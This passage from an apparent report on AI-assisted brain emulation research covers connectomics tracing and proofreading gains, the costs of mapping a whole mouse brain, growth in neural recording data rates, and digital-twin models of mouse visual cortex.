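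The staff estimates can be reconciled with the overall pace in a similar way. Under Ho and Whitfill's assumptions, with labour at a third of research spending, the fourfold gain in labour that staff reported in March speeds up research by a factor of 1.6, and the twelvefold gain they reported in October speeds it up by 2.3. The 1.7 implied by METR's figures lies between the two. This agreement is weak support, because the labour share is a guess and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, but it shows that large gains for individuals can be consistent with a modest gain for the company. With the same labour share and no extra compute, doubling the pace again would take an eightfold gain in what each researcher can do.

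## Brain wiring maps from the worm to the mouse

Connectomics, the making of wiring maps, provides neuroscience's closest equivalent to METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. Researchers have made such maps for four decades, and many of the maps have rough figures for the money or human labour they took. Over the past ten years neural networks have taken over most of the tracing, which makes connectomics the best-documented case of machine learning speeding up neuroscience.

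### From tissue to map

Researchers first perfuse the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure. They usually stain it with heavy metals such as osmium to make cell membranes visible under an electron microscope. The MICrONS team then cut its mouse cortex into very thin slices and photographed them. The team that mapped the male fruit fly cut the tissue into larger blocks. A beam of ions shaved about 8 nanometres off the face of a block, an electron microscope photographed the fresh surface, and the cycle repeated. This method gives finer detail from layer to layer but destroys the tissue, so nobody can photograph it again.

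The images have to be sharp because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, are about 50 nanometres wide. Connectomics researchers generally want each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) to measure 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, images of a whole mouse brain would take up about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes.

Software then aligns the images so that each fibre lines up from one image to the next. According to International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Google's researchers use a generative model to smooth the gaps where two blocks meet, which makes the later steps easier. Other programs trace the neurons and mark the synapses.

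Finally, people proofread the result to repair neurons that the software has split or merged. Even rare errors add up. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a one-millimetre axon crosses 50,000 images if the layers are 20 nanometres thick. A program that went wrong once in every 10,000 images would make five mistakes along it.

### How the tracing programs work

Older tracing programs first looked for the boundaries between cells, then grouped the pixels that no boundary separated. *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (Jain and Januszewski, 2018) describes flood-filling networks, which do both at once. The program starts from a single pixel inside a neuron, and a neural network predicts which of the surrounding pixels belong to the same object. The program adds those pixels, moves to the edge of the enlarged region and runs the network again. The region spreads along the neuron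 until the network finds no more pixels to add.

Google and the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology also devised a measure of the improvement called the expected run length, which is the average distance one can follow a neuron from a random point before the tracing goes wrong. On a small piece of zebra finch brain, flood-filling networks were about ten times as accurate as earlier deep learning methods. The score is useful for planning because, if the distance between mistakes grows tenfold, people have about a tenth as many to correct.

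PATHFINDER, which Google and its collaborators introduced in 2025, also considers the shape of the whole neuron. It divides the images into fragments, lists the ways the fragments might fit together, and scores how plausible each resulting neuron looks. An axon that doubled back to join another cell's body, for example, should score badly even if the images at the join were ambiguous. When the developers tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. They calculate that people could proofread up to 84 times faster as a result.

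The 84-fold figure compares proofreading after PATHFINDER with earlier estimates of the work needed for a whole mouse brain, not with a second team that proofread the same tissue without it. If those estimates were too high, so is the gain. The figure is also a best case, since it is given as "up to" 84 times. A tenfold drop in errors would not by itself make proofreaders 84 times faster, so the rest of the gain must come from errors that are quicker to fix or from the assumptions behind the older estimates.

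Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report that Google has since improved PATHFINDER's speed and accuracy by adding synthetic neurons to its training data, but they don't say by how much. Synthetic neurons suit a program that judges shapes, since it presumably needs many realistic examples and people have proofread few complete mammalian neurons.

### Forty years of maps

In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge published the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Gerry Rubin, then a graduate student in the same laboratory, recalls that it had bought a large computer for the job. After about two years the group realised the computer was far too weak, and they traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost at $16,500 per neuron in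 2025 money, or about $5 million for the worm.

The fruit fly was the next animal with a much larger brain to be fully mapped. In 2020 Google, the Janelia research campus and others released a map of half a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons, which people had spent about 50 person-years correcting. A map of a whole female brain, with about 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024. Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain* gives the total length of its wiring as 149.2 metres, or about a millimetre per neuron. This finished map came five years after Google released an automatic tracing of a whole female brain in 2019.

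Janelia announced the male map in October 2025 in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system*, and *Cell* published it on 3 September 2026. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) describe how they made it. Seven microscopes ran for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels. Flood-filling networks traced the neurons, and people then spent an estimated 44 person-years proofreading them. The map contains 166,691 neurons and covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The work took about four years, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, although Januszewski and Jain describe it as the result of a ten-year partnership.

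If a person-year is 2,000 hours, proofreading took about four hours per neuron for the 2020 map and 32 minutes for the male one.

| Map | Neurons | Proofreading time per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Half a female fly brain (2020) | 25,000 | about 4 hours |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord (2025) | 166,691 | about 32 minutes |
| Cubic millimetre of human cortex (unfinished) | about 16,000 | over 3.5 hours |
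| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex (unfinished) | about 120,000 | 40 hours or more |

The seven- to eightfold improvement in five years is probably the best measurement of human labour saved anywhere in connectomics, since it comes from finished maps. Quality does not seem to have suffered, because Berg and colleagues find their map at least about as complete as earlier ones. But the comparison isn't entirely fair. The male map's total includes sensory axons whose cell bodies lie outside the tissue, and its visual regions contain many small neurons of the same types, which are presumably easier to check. Proofreaders also had better software and more practice, so the tracing networks didn't produce the whole gain.

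The mouse figure is Schons's and the human one comes from Zanichelli and colleagues. Mammalian neurons are larger than a fly's and branch in more complicated ways. The human tissue is a slab only 170 micrometres thick, so most of a neuron's branches lie outside it, which may be why its neurons take less time to proofread than the mouse's. People had fully proofread only 104 of them when the human map was first released. The MICrONS map of mouse cortex is further along. Bae and colleagues count 1,046,656 edits by September 2024, but proofreaders corrected the neurons that particular studies needed, so some are far more complete than others. Proofreading all 120,000 neurons at 40 hours each would take about 2,400 person-years. With PATHFINDER's best-case gain, it would take 29 person-years, less than the male fly took.

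The cheapest maps so far are of zebrafish larvae, at roughly $100 per neuron according to Zanichelli and colleagues. That is 165 times cheaper per neuron than the worm map, equivalent to the cost halving about every five years since 1986. The figure covers everything from preparing the sample to proofreading, but it is partly a forecast because proofreading of the zebrafish brains was still under way when they wrote. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still called the fully proofread map "upcoming". The figure also combines the effects of AI and faster microscopes. At $100 for each of its 86 billion neurons, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map.

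### Less work for proofreaders

Researchers now apply machine learning to proofreading itself. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) tested this on the male fly project. In one of the project's routines, the software shows a proofreader two fragments and the place where they might join, and the proofreader accepts or rejects the join. Proofreaders accept only about a fifth of these suggestions. Huang and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 past decisions and tested it on 20,000 others. People could have found 90 per cent of the correct joins by checking only the 20 per cent of suggestions that the network ranked highest.

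They also let the network work alone. The fly's tracing contained about 90 million segments, and people could not examine most of the small ones because there were too many. The network went through about a million of these and attached 200,000 to neurons, with an expected error rate below 3 per cent. A person handling 200 fragments a day would have needed about four years. As with Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic, the work improved the result but saved little time, because nobody would have done it by hand. The equivalent of four person-years of work raised the share of connections with an identified neuron at both ends by only 1.3 percentage points. In the finished map that share is 40.1 per cent, and every further ten points would take about 30 person-years of manual work at the same rate, or more if the remaining fragments are smaller.

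A program trained on one animal may fail on another. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, collected 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, with more than 4.5 million images, and trained a single network on all of them. The network matched human accuracy across the four species at correcting splits and recognising merges. They do not claim the same for repairing the merges it finds. This matters because, as Huang and colleagues note, merges generally take people longer to fix than splits, so developers tune tracing programs to avoid merges even though this produces more splits.

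Brown and colleagues found that the network improved with more data, which supports the idea that proofread neurons help improve later tracing. They also found that its accuracy falls on tissue unlike the training data, but that a measure of how different the new tissue is predicts where this will happen. A laboratory could use that measure to decide which parts of a new brain need human proofreaders. No one appears to have measured how many hours this would save on a whole map.

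Smaller gains keep appearing. *Probe-EM* (2026) describes a method that cut manual proofreading time by 33.4 per cent, making that step 1.5 times as fast. Older claims were larger. *Focused Proofreading* (2014) estimated that directing people to the most doubtful joins would make reconstruction three to five times faster, and Neuroscience News' *Ten Fold Speed Up For the Reconstruction of Neural Networks* reported a tenfold gain from webKnossos, a program that lets people steer through the tissue as if flying. These factors can't be meaningfully multiplied, because each has a different baseline and several methods remove the same errors. Better manual tracing also matters much less once a network does most of the tracing.

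### Faster imaging, swollen tissue and barcodes

Imaging has sped up too, mostly through better microscopes and more of them. In 2017, *A connectome of a learning and memory center* reported five weeks of imaging that covered 0.00024 cubic millimetres of fly brain. Berg and colleagues imaged 0.082 cubic millimetres at the same resolution, about 340 times as much. If the 2017 project used one microscope, each of the later microscopes was about four times faster.

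SmartEM uses machine learning during imaging. The microscope scans the whole slice quickly, and a neural network picks out the small areas where a poor image would probably cause tracing errors. The microscope then rescans only those areas slowly. Its developers reported that this made imaging about seven times faster on a commercial single-beam electron microscope.

The gain on a large project could be much smaller. The fastest microscopes use 91 beams and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the microscopes average 100 to 200 million over months of continuous use because of interruptions such as downtime and sample changes. If scanning takes about a twentieth of the total time, by Amdahl's law a sevenfold faster scan would save less than 5 per cent of that total. Robots that changed samples quickly and kept the machines running would help far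 more.

Expansion microscopy avoids electron microscopes. Researchers embed a thin section of tissue in a gel that swells in water, which typically makes the tissue 4 to 16 times larger in each direction, and sometimes 40 times. An ordinary light microscope, which normally can't resolve details much below 250 nanometres, can then resolve details of 20 nanometres or less. In 2025, an expansion method called LICONN traced neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as the best electron microscopy. The researchers used flood-filling networks and then proofread the results by hand. Their microscope took six and a half hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres, so it would need about 370 years for a whole mouse brain, compared with roughly 80 for one 91-beam electron microscope. But it was a standard light microscope and far cheaper, so a laboratory could buy many more of them.

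Expansion microscopy also keeps the tissue's proteins in place, so researchers can label them in the same images that show the wiring. The LICONN team trained networks to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the structure alone, which could reduce the rounds of staining. But the main advance was a new method of preparing tissue, and there is little sign that AI tools sped it up.

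Barcoding could remove much of the need for perfect tracing. The non-profit E11 Bio (2024) is developing PRISM, a system in which each neuron makes its own combination of proteins. Researchers stain for the proteins in several rounds and read the combination, or barcode, in each piece of a neuron. Two pieces with the same barcode probably belong to the same cell, even if the slice between them is missing. Losing a slice would therefore do less damage, which might prevent some of the failed attempts that slow neuroscience.

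Twenty-five proteins, each either present or absent, give about 33 million possible barcodes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that in a human brain about 10 million neurons, a small fraction of the total, would still share both a barcode and a synaptic connection. Getting the barcodes into the cells is harder. Researchers usually deliver the genes with viruses, and one of the better ones, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. The cells must also be alive to make the proteins, so barcoding a human brain would require gene delivery throughout a living person's brain, and for now the method is better suited to mice.

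### A whole mouse brain

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in half a cubic centimetre. E11 Bio estimated the cost and time of mapping one with electron microscopes, adapting its figures from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Imaging would cost $300 million over 5 years, and alignment and segmentation would cost $400 million a year for 2 years. Proofreading would take 7 to 15 years and cost $7–21 billion. E11 Bio also puts proofreading at $2 billion a year, which would total $14–30 billion over that period, so one of its figures must be wrong. The calculations below use the lower total of $7–21 billion.

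If the steps run one after another and proofreading takes 10 years, the map takes 17 years and costs about $8–22 billion. With PATHFINDER's best-case gain, proofreading would take about six weeks and cost about $80–250 million.

| Gain in proofreading | Years for the map | Overall speed-up | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 1 | 8.1–22.1 |
| 10 times | 8 | 2.1 | 1.8–3.2 |
| 84 times | 7.1 | 2.4 | 1.2–1.4 |
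| Unlimited | 7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The schedule is nearly the same whether the true gain is 84-fold or 10-fold, because imaging and segmentation take seven years in either case. The cost depends more on the gain, but most of the saving still comes from the first tenfold. After an 84-fold gain, alignment and segmentation make up well over half of the remaining cost. Both run on computers, so cheaper computing could reduce the cost further, provided that PATHFINDER doesn't need much more computing than the programs in the estimate.

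An independent calculation by Zanichelli and colleagues supports the imaging figures. Twenty 91-beam microscopes, each recording 200 million voxels a second around the clock, would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A microscope costs up to $10 million, and its maintenance costs about as much again over three to five years, so twenty would cost up to $400 million, close to the $300 million in the estimate. At 100 million voxels a second, the work would take twice as long or need twice as many microscopes.

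The proofreading figures are less reliable. At Schons's 40 hours per neuron, 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, and $7–21 billion would pay proofreaders only $2.50 to $7.50 an hour. The cost estimate either assumes much faster proofreading or is too low. An 84-fold speedup from 40 hours per neuron would still leave 33 million hours of work, or about 17,000 person-years. Finishing that in six weeks would take about 140,000 people. A more realistic plan would have about 3,300 people proofread throughout the five years of imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

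Overlapping the steps would shorten the schedule, and so would buying more microscopes. A group with forty could image the brain in half the time. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that fixed tissue lasts, so researchers can divide it among as many machines as they can afford and image it for as long as they like, which they can't do with a living animal. The seven years left after PATHFINDER are therefore due more to budget than to biology. Connectomics labs can buy more microscopes much as machine learning labs can buy more chips, although electron microscopes are scarcer and take longer to build into a working facility.

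The 2.4-fold speed-up is a projection for a map that nobody has started. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain. The projection is slightly higher than METR's 1.9 for Anthropic, but it combines a best-case gain with an estimate of costs, whereas METR compared benchmark scores that the company had already achieved.

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. If costs grew in proportion, a human map would cost about $3 trillion, compared with $1.2–1.4 billion for the mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Even if AI made proofreading free, a human map would be impractical without much faster or cheaper imaging. Expansion microscopy might provide it, but no one has tried the technique on anything near that scale.

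### Missing from the maps

Even a finished map leaves out some of the wiring. In the male fly map, the program that detected synapses missed about a fifth of them, and nearly a fifth of those it reported were false. Most of the other gaps come from tiny fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron. Random omissions might not matter much, because strongly connected neurons usually share many synapses. The omissions would matter if the program tended to miss certain types of synapse.

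Electron microscopy also shows very little of a brain's chemistry. A map shows that one neuron has a synapse onto another, but it does not directly show which chemical the synapse releases, which receptors are on the other side or how strongly the second neuron responds. It also does not show ion channels, the pores that determine how easily a neuron fires. These differ between neurons, so two with the same shape and connections can behave differently.

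Machine learning can recover part of this. Berg and colleagues used a program to predict each neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses. LICONN's protein labels distinguish excitatory synapses, which make the next cell more likely to fire, from inhibitory ones. They also reveal gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Gap junctions are about 2 nanometres wide, and electron microscopy usually misses them. But researchers have to know which proteins to look for. Hundreds of signalling molecules called neuropeptides also drift between cells without any synapse, and no wiring map can show where they go.

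Recordings from the same animal, like those the MICrONS team made, can fill in some of the missing properties. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that such recordings will never cover more than a tiny fraction of the cells in a human brain. They therefore propose learning how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and applying the resulting rules to larger brains. No one knows whether rules from a fly would hold in a human.

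Finally, a connectome shows the brain as it was at death. Synapses grow, shrink and disappear within minutes or over weeks, and researchers can't yet track these changes reliably across a whole brain. An emulation that could learn would need the rules that govern these changes, but a connectome contains only their results.

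## How much brain activity has been recorded

Recordings of living brains have to supply much of what wiring maps leave out. Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. An ideal recording would capture every spike of every neuron while the animal lived normally. All current methods fall far short of that, and AI tools can make up only part of the difference.

### Electrodes

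The oldest method is to place an electrode close enough to a neuron to pick up its spikes. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* dates the first recording of several neurons at once to 1929, in a frog's nerve. Many laboratories now use Neuropixels, a silicon needle 70 micrometres wide and 20 thick, with up to several thousand recording sites. Musacchio (2026) explains in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* that each site picks up a mixture of signals from nearby neurons, and each neuron's spikes reach several neighbouring sites. Software then uses the pattern across the sites to work out which neuron fired, a step called spike sorting.

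Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond and can reach deep parts of the brain, but they detect only the neurons beside the needle. Researchers usually record hundreds of neurons at once in a mouse, or a few thousand with several needles. Each needle damages the tissue it passes through, so researchers can't cover the whole brain by adding more. Recordings may also miss quiet neurons entirely, because spike sorting favours neurons with large or frequent spikes (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021, *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*).

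In people, researchers have mostly used Neuropixels probes during brain surgery. One study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe recorded up to about 100 neurons from a single insertion, for 10 to 20 minutes. The patient's brain moves with every heartbeat and breath, and the more it moves, the fewer neurons the probe picks up.

### Calcium and voltage imaging

In calcium imaging, researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and film the glow through a microscope. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so the glow tracks the neuron's activity. Brain tissue scatters light, which limits how deep the microscope can see. Two-photon microscopes use infrared light, which scatters less, and reach 600 to 800 micrometres into the cortex. Three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres but are usually slower and heat the tissue more. Most of a mouse's neurons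 are out of reach of both. About 52 million of its roughly 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and fewer than 9 million are in the neocortex, where most of this imaging takes place.

Calcium imaging is also slow. The glow of a widely used indicator, GCaMP7f, takes about 150 milliseconds to fade by half, so spikes a few milliseconds apart blur together. Newer indicators fade in about 40 milliseconds, but the microscope also limits speed. It scans the tissue point by point, so recording more neurons means spending less time on each one or returning to it less often. A typical system films a single layer 30 times a second and a volume only one to five times a second. The largest recording so far covered about a million neurons of mouse cortex, twice a second. An earlier study estimated that a glass window replacing the top of the skull gives access to between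 800,000 and 1.1 million neurons, so the next large increase will probably have to come from imaging deeper tissue.

The animal needs weeks of preparation. Researchers usually inject a virus that carries the indicator gene, wait a few days to several weeks for the neurons to make the protein, and implant the window. Breeding mice that inherit the gene avoids the injection, but developing such a line takes months or years. The light also bleaches the indicator and can harm the cells, which limits the length of each session.

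Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage, so it can detect single spikes. But these proteins work only in the cell membrane, which has far less room for them than the inside of the cell, and the signal is dim. It changes by 2 to 50 per cent for a voltage change about the size of a spike, whereas calcium signals can change by more than 1,000 per cent. Researchers compensate with stronger light, and the damage this causes usually limits sessions to minutes. In mice, one group recorded just over 300 neurons 400 times a second for more than 20 minutes.

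### Movement and coverage

Most large recordings require the animal's head to stay still. Mice can run on a treadmill or explore a virtual maze with their heads clamped, but they can't fight, mate or build nests. Microscopes weighing under 3 grams can record about 1,000 neurons at a time while a mouse moves freely. Movement is a bigger problem in the worm *C. elegans*, even though it has only about 300 neurons. Schons reports that the best recordings capture about half of them when the worm is held still and less than a third when it crawls.

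Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that no method has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with enough resolution to see single spikes. The closest attempts recorded about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and 50 per cent of a worm's neurons, generally too slowly to resolve spikes. Urai and colleagues, who don't apply the 90 per cent threshold, write that whole-brain recordings of worms and larval zebrafish already exist.

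Recordings also cover little of an animal's life. The MICrONS sessions total nearly 20 hours, about a thousandth of a laboratory mouse's two- to three-year lifespan. They captured only electrical activity, measured through calcium. Researchers have sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of other chemicals that influence how neurons behave.

### Growth since the 1950s

Using 56 studies, Stevenson and Kording (2011) found in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. They predicted that physiologists would be able to record about 1,000 neurons within roughly 15 years. At their rate, the number would grow about fourfold in that time. Electrode recordings have grown from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand, so the prediction was, if anything, too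 cautious.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a blog post, fitted several curves to an updated set of studies, including one that assumed steady growth and one that allowed growth to speed up. Stevenson then repeated the analysis with slightly different models and got somewhat longer doubling times. These differences come mostly from the choice of curve, because a method that gives more weight to the largest recordings also gives more weight to recent ones.

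The number of neurons recorded is an incomplete measure, because a microscope that samples each neuron only twice a second misses most of its activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore multiply the number of neurons by how often each one is sampled, capped at 200 times a second. By this measure, recording 3,000 neurons with electrodes produces 600,000 values a second, nearly a third of the 2 million from the million-neuron calcium recording. They find that this data rate has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Their short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), gives a slower long-run rate of about fivefold per decade since the 1980s.

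| Measure | Source | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons at once, electrodes, 1950s to 2011 | Stevenson and Kording | 7.4 years |
| Neurons at once, electrodes, steady growth | xcorr | 4.5 years |
| Neurons at once, electrodes, Stevenson's reanalysis | xcorr | 4.5 to 5.6 years |
| Neurons at once, electrodes, accelerating growth | xcorr | 3.6 years at present |
| Neurons at once, imaging | xcorr | just under 2 years |
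| Data rate since 2008 | calculated from Zanichelli and colleagues | 2.6 years |
| Data rate since the 1980s | calculated from State of Brain Emulation Report | 4.3 years |

The two data-rate figures amount to growth of about 31 and 17 per cent a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The comparison isn't exact, because the data rate is for the best single recording and the chip figure is for the world's total. Running more microscopes would also yield more data but would not help anyone record a whole brain at once.

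### The distance to a whole brain

Schons compares today's recordings with what recording a whole brain would require. He takes the current best to be one million neurons sampled 20 times a second, or 20 million values a second. Sampling all 70 million neurons of a mouse 200 times a second would produce 14 billion values a second, and sampling a human brain's 86 billion neurons at the same rate would produce 17.2 trillion. However, the report he co-wrote puts the million-neuron recording at 2 samples a second, which makes both gaps ten times larger.

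| Brain | Values needed per second | Gap from 20 million | Gap from 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 14 billion | 700 times | 7,000 times |
| Human | 17.2 trillion | 860,000 times | 8.6 million times |

The powers of ten printed in Schons's article are about ten times too small for all three of these rates. The errors cancel when the rates are compared, so the gaps hardly change, but his account of past progress is affected. In the 1980s researchers could record about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 values a second. An increase from that to 20 million values a second is a 20,000-fold gain, not the 1,000-fold gain he gives. If the newer recordings take 2 samples a second, the gain is 2,000-fold.

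If the data rate of neural recordings kept doubling every 2.6 years, it would take 24 to 33 years to reach the rate needed to record a whole mouse brain. If it doubled every 4.3 years, it would take 41 to 55 years. Urai and colleagues extrapolated from the number of neurons recorded and estimated two decades to a century. At the same two doubling times, 2.6 and 4.3 years, a human brain would take 50 to 99 years.

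These dates are probably too early, because they assume no physical limit on the growth. Light can't reach most of the brain, and electrodes can't cover it without destroying it. The target could be lower, though. Neurons in rodent cortex fire about four times a second on average. If that held for the whole mouse brain, a list of every spike would have about 280 million entries a second, a fiftieth of the 14 billion. A microscope would still have to check each neuron often enough to catch the spikes, but researchers might not need to record every neuron if the ones they recorded represented the rest.

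### Neural samples and words

Language models improved so quickly partly because people had already written an enormous amount of text. Neuroscientists have started to pool recordings into similar collections. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) combined 323 recording sessions from the visual cortex of 73 mice, covering 2.3 million neurons. They count this as more than 150 billion "neural tokens", by analogy with the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. The dataset is one of the largest collections of single-neuron recordings.

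AI companies rarely disclose how much text their latest models learn from. If we assume 15 trillion tokens for illustration, the mouse collection is a hundredth of that size. But the two kinds of token are not equivalent, because a neural token in this count is one measurement of one neuron. The collection has 150 billion tokens from 2.3 million neurons, or about 65,000 measurements per neuron. At 6 to 14 measurements a second, that is between 80 minutes and three hours of recording per neuron. The 323 sessions therefore add up to roughly 400 to 1,000 hours of recording, much of it made while the mice watched video clips and pictures.

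A person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 750 million hours to read 15 trillion, so the gap measured in hours is closer to a millionfold than a hundredfold. That exaggerates the gap, since recording 7,000 neurons for an hour reveals more than recording one, but counting tokens understates it, because neurons in the same session respond to the same video and many respond alike. Willeke and colleagues got good predictions from just 60,000 neurons in eight mice, probably because of this redundancy. *iBrain* (2026), which pooled 7,160 hours of electrode recordings, found that gains became smaller beyond 2,000 hours, and offers the same explanation.

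The number of tokens also depends on how often the microscope takes a measurement. For training, Willeke and colleagues filled in values between the real measurements to reach 30 samples a second. They deliberately left these values out of their token count. Including them would have raised the total to between 320 and 750 billion tokens without adding any information.

A neuron in one mouse has no exact counterpart in another, whereas words keep roughly the same meaning from one document to the next. Willeke and colleagues' model therefore has to learn 128 numbers for each neuron, or about 290 million in total. Recordings from other mice can teach a model how visual cortex generally behaves, but to emulate a particular brain, researchers also need to know how that brain's own neurons behave, either from recordings or by inference from its structure. Collecting as many tokens of neural data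 as a language model reads would not by itself solve this problem.

### What AI speeds up in recording

Researchers could not process recordings from thousands of sites without automated spike sorting. Musacchio describes Kilosort4, a program that finds spikes using simple templates, then learns better templates from the recording and groups the spikes by neuron. To decide whether two groups belong to the same neuron, it checks whether merging them would produce spikes closer together in time than one neuron can fire. But in 2021 Urai and colleagues noted that the field had not agreed on how to sort spikes, so researchers may not all accept a faster program's results.

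Faster analysis does not shorten the time it takes to prepare animals for recording. *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* describes software that removes a major bottleneck in processing long recordings from rats. The rats first practised pressing a lever at set times, in two sessions a day, until they stopped improving. They then had surgery and a week of recovery before recording began. An automated cage trained the rats, which saved the experimenters time but did not shorten the training.

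Suppose a mouse study takes twelve weeks: three for the indicator to appear, two for the mouse to get used to the apparatus, one for recording and six for analysis. Instant analysis would halve the time to a result. But if the laboratory already analyses one mouse's data while it prepares the next, it would collect no more data in a year than before. AI that helps only with analysis therefore does little to close the data-rate gap. Most of the past growth came from better ways of making electrodes and, according to xcorr, from light sensors that the phone and telecommunications industries had made cheap.

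AI could help more where software limits the recording. Schons says no current algorithm can follow a crawling worm, whose head swings almost twice its own width each second while its body twists into loops. Better tracking software could let researchers follow a larger share of a moving worm's neurons without a new microscope. Motion correction also matters in human recordings, where the brain's pulsing reduces the number of neurons researchers can record. In mice, the bigger obstacles are imaging depth and dim indicators. AI might help design brighter indicator proteins, but researchers would still have to test each one in living neurons.

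AI could also help researchers choose what to record. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passively recording a brain often isn't enough to determine a model's parameters, because different parameter values can produce the same activity. Researchers can distinguish between these values by switching particular neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, and recording how other neurons respond. A program that picked the most informative neurons to switch, much as a digital twin can pick images, would give researchers more information from each hour with the animal. The redundancy in the pooled datasets suggests that this could help a lot. But *iBrain* suggests that future gains may also depend on recording more subjects and a wider range of tasks, and an animal needs time to learn each new task.

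## Tests of models trained on brain recordings

Machine learning might make up for some of the missing measurements if a network could learn how a brain works from existing recordings. Most attempts so far train networks on recordings alone. Some fruit fly models start from a wiring map instead and need few recordings or none.

### How a digital twin works

A digital twin of visual cortex predicts how an animal's recorded neurons will respond to a video. The best-documented example is the network in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Its core, which all the neurons share, turns the video into 512 features at each place in the picture. A feature might be an edge moving to the left, though the network learns its own features. Each neuron has its own readout, which consists of a location in the picture and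 512 weights for how strongly the neuron responds to each feature there. The neuron's predicted activity is the weighted sum of the features at that location. Two smaller parts adjust for where the mouse is looking and for how alert it is, judged by its running and pupil width.

To train the twin, researchers show a mouse videos while a microscope records its neurons. The computer adjusts all the parts of the network to reduce the difference between predicted and recorded activity. The researchers then test the twin on videos that were not used in training. Its score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the correlation a perfect model would reach. The division is necessary because a neuron responds a little differently each time the mouse sees the same clip. If this variation limits a perfect model to a correlation of 0.5, a twin that reaches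 0.4 scores 0.8.

### New mice and new images

Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. They trained the shared core of a neural network on eight of the mice, using more than 900 minutes of video and about 66,000 neurons. They then froze the core and fitted only the rest of the network to four new mice. Complete networks trained from scratch on each new mouse needed more than 60 minutes of recording before the typical neuron scored above 0.65 in every mouse, while networks with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes.

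The shared core also helped the twins, which were trained only on natural videos, predict responses to still photographs, flashing dots, moving dots, noise patterns and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, twins with the shared core scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of recording, while those without it needed over an hour. Neuroscientists have long used such patterns to find the angle of line to which a neuron responds most strongly. In three more mice, Wang and colleagues measured this angle in the real neurons and in the twins. Among the 43 per cent of neurons with a reasonably clear preference, the two measurements typically differed by 7 degrees.

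Halving the recording time greatly speeds up that step but does little to shorten an ordinary study, because the mice still needed surgery and at least five days of recovery before an hour in front of the screen. The saving matters more when recording time is scarce. The MICrONS team had to finish 14 scans of one mouse within about a week, which left an average of 42 minutes of training video per scan. Twins trained on one scan each had median scores of 0.48 to 0.65, and the shared core raised these to between 0.58 and 0.76. The team then cut up the brain, but researchers can still run new videos through the twin.

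The MICrONS twin also contains some information about anatomy, although it was not trained on any. From a neuron's 512 readout weights, a simple classifier identified the neuron's visual area, out of four, with 68 per cent accuracy and its type, out of 11, with 32 per cent accuracy. Guessing would give 25 and 9 per cent respectively. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which the weights helped to predict which neurons had synapses with each other, even after accounting for how close together the neurons were. A neuron's function, at least as these weights describe it, is therefore only loosely related to its shape and wiring.

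### Forecasting a whole fish brain

The mouse twins cover a tiny part of the brain. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, recorded 71,721 neurons across almost the whole brain of one larval zebrafish for two hours, measuring activity about every 0.9 seconds. The fish's head was fixed, and it saw nine kinds of moving or flashing scene, some of which it controlled with its tail. A model has to forecast the next 30 seconds of every neuron's activity from either the last few seconds or the last few minutes. Its score is the average size of its errors, so lower is better.

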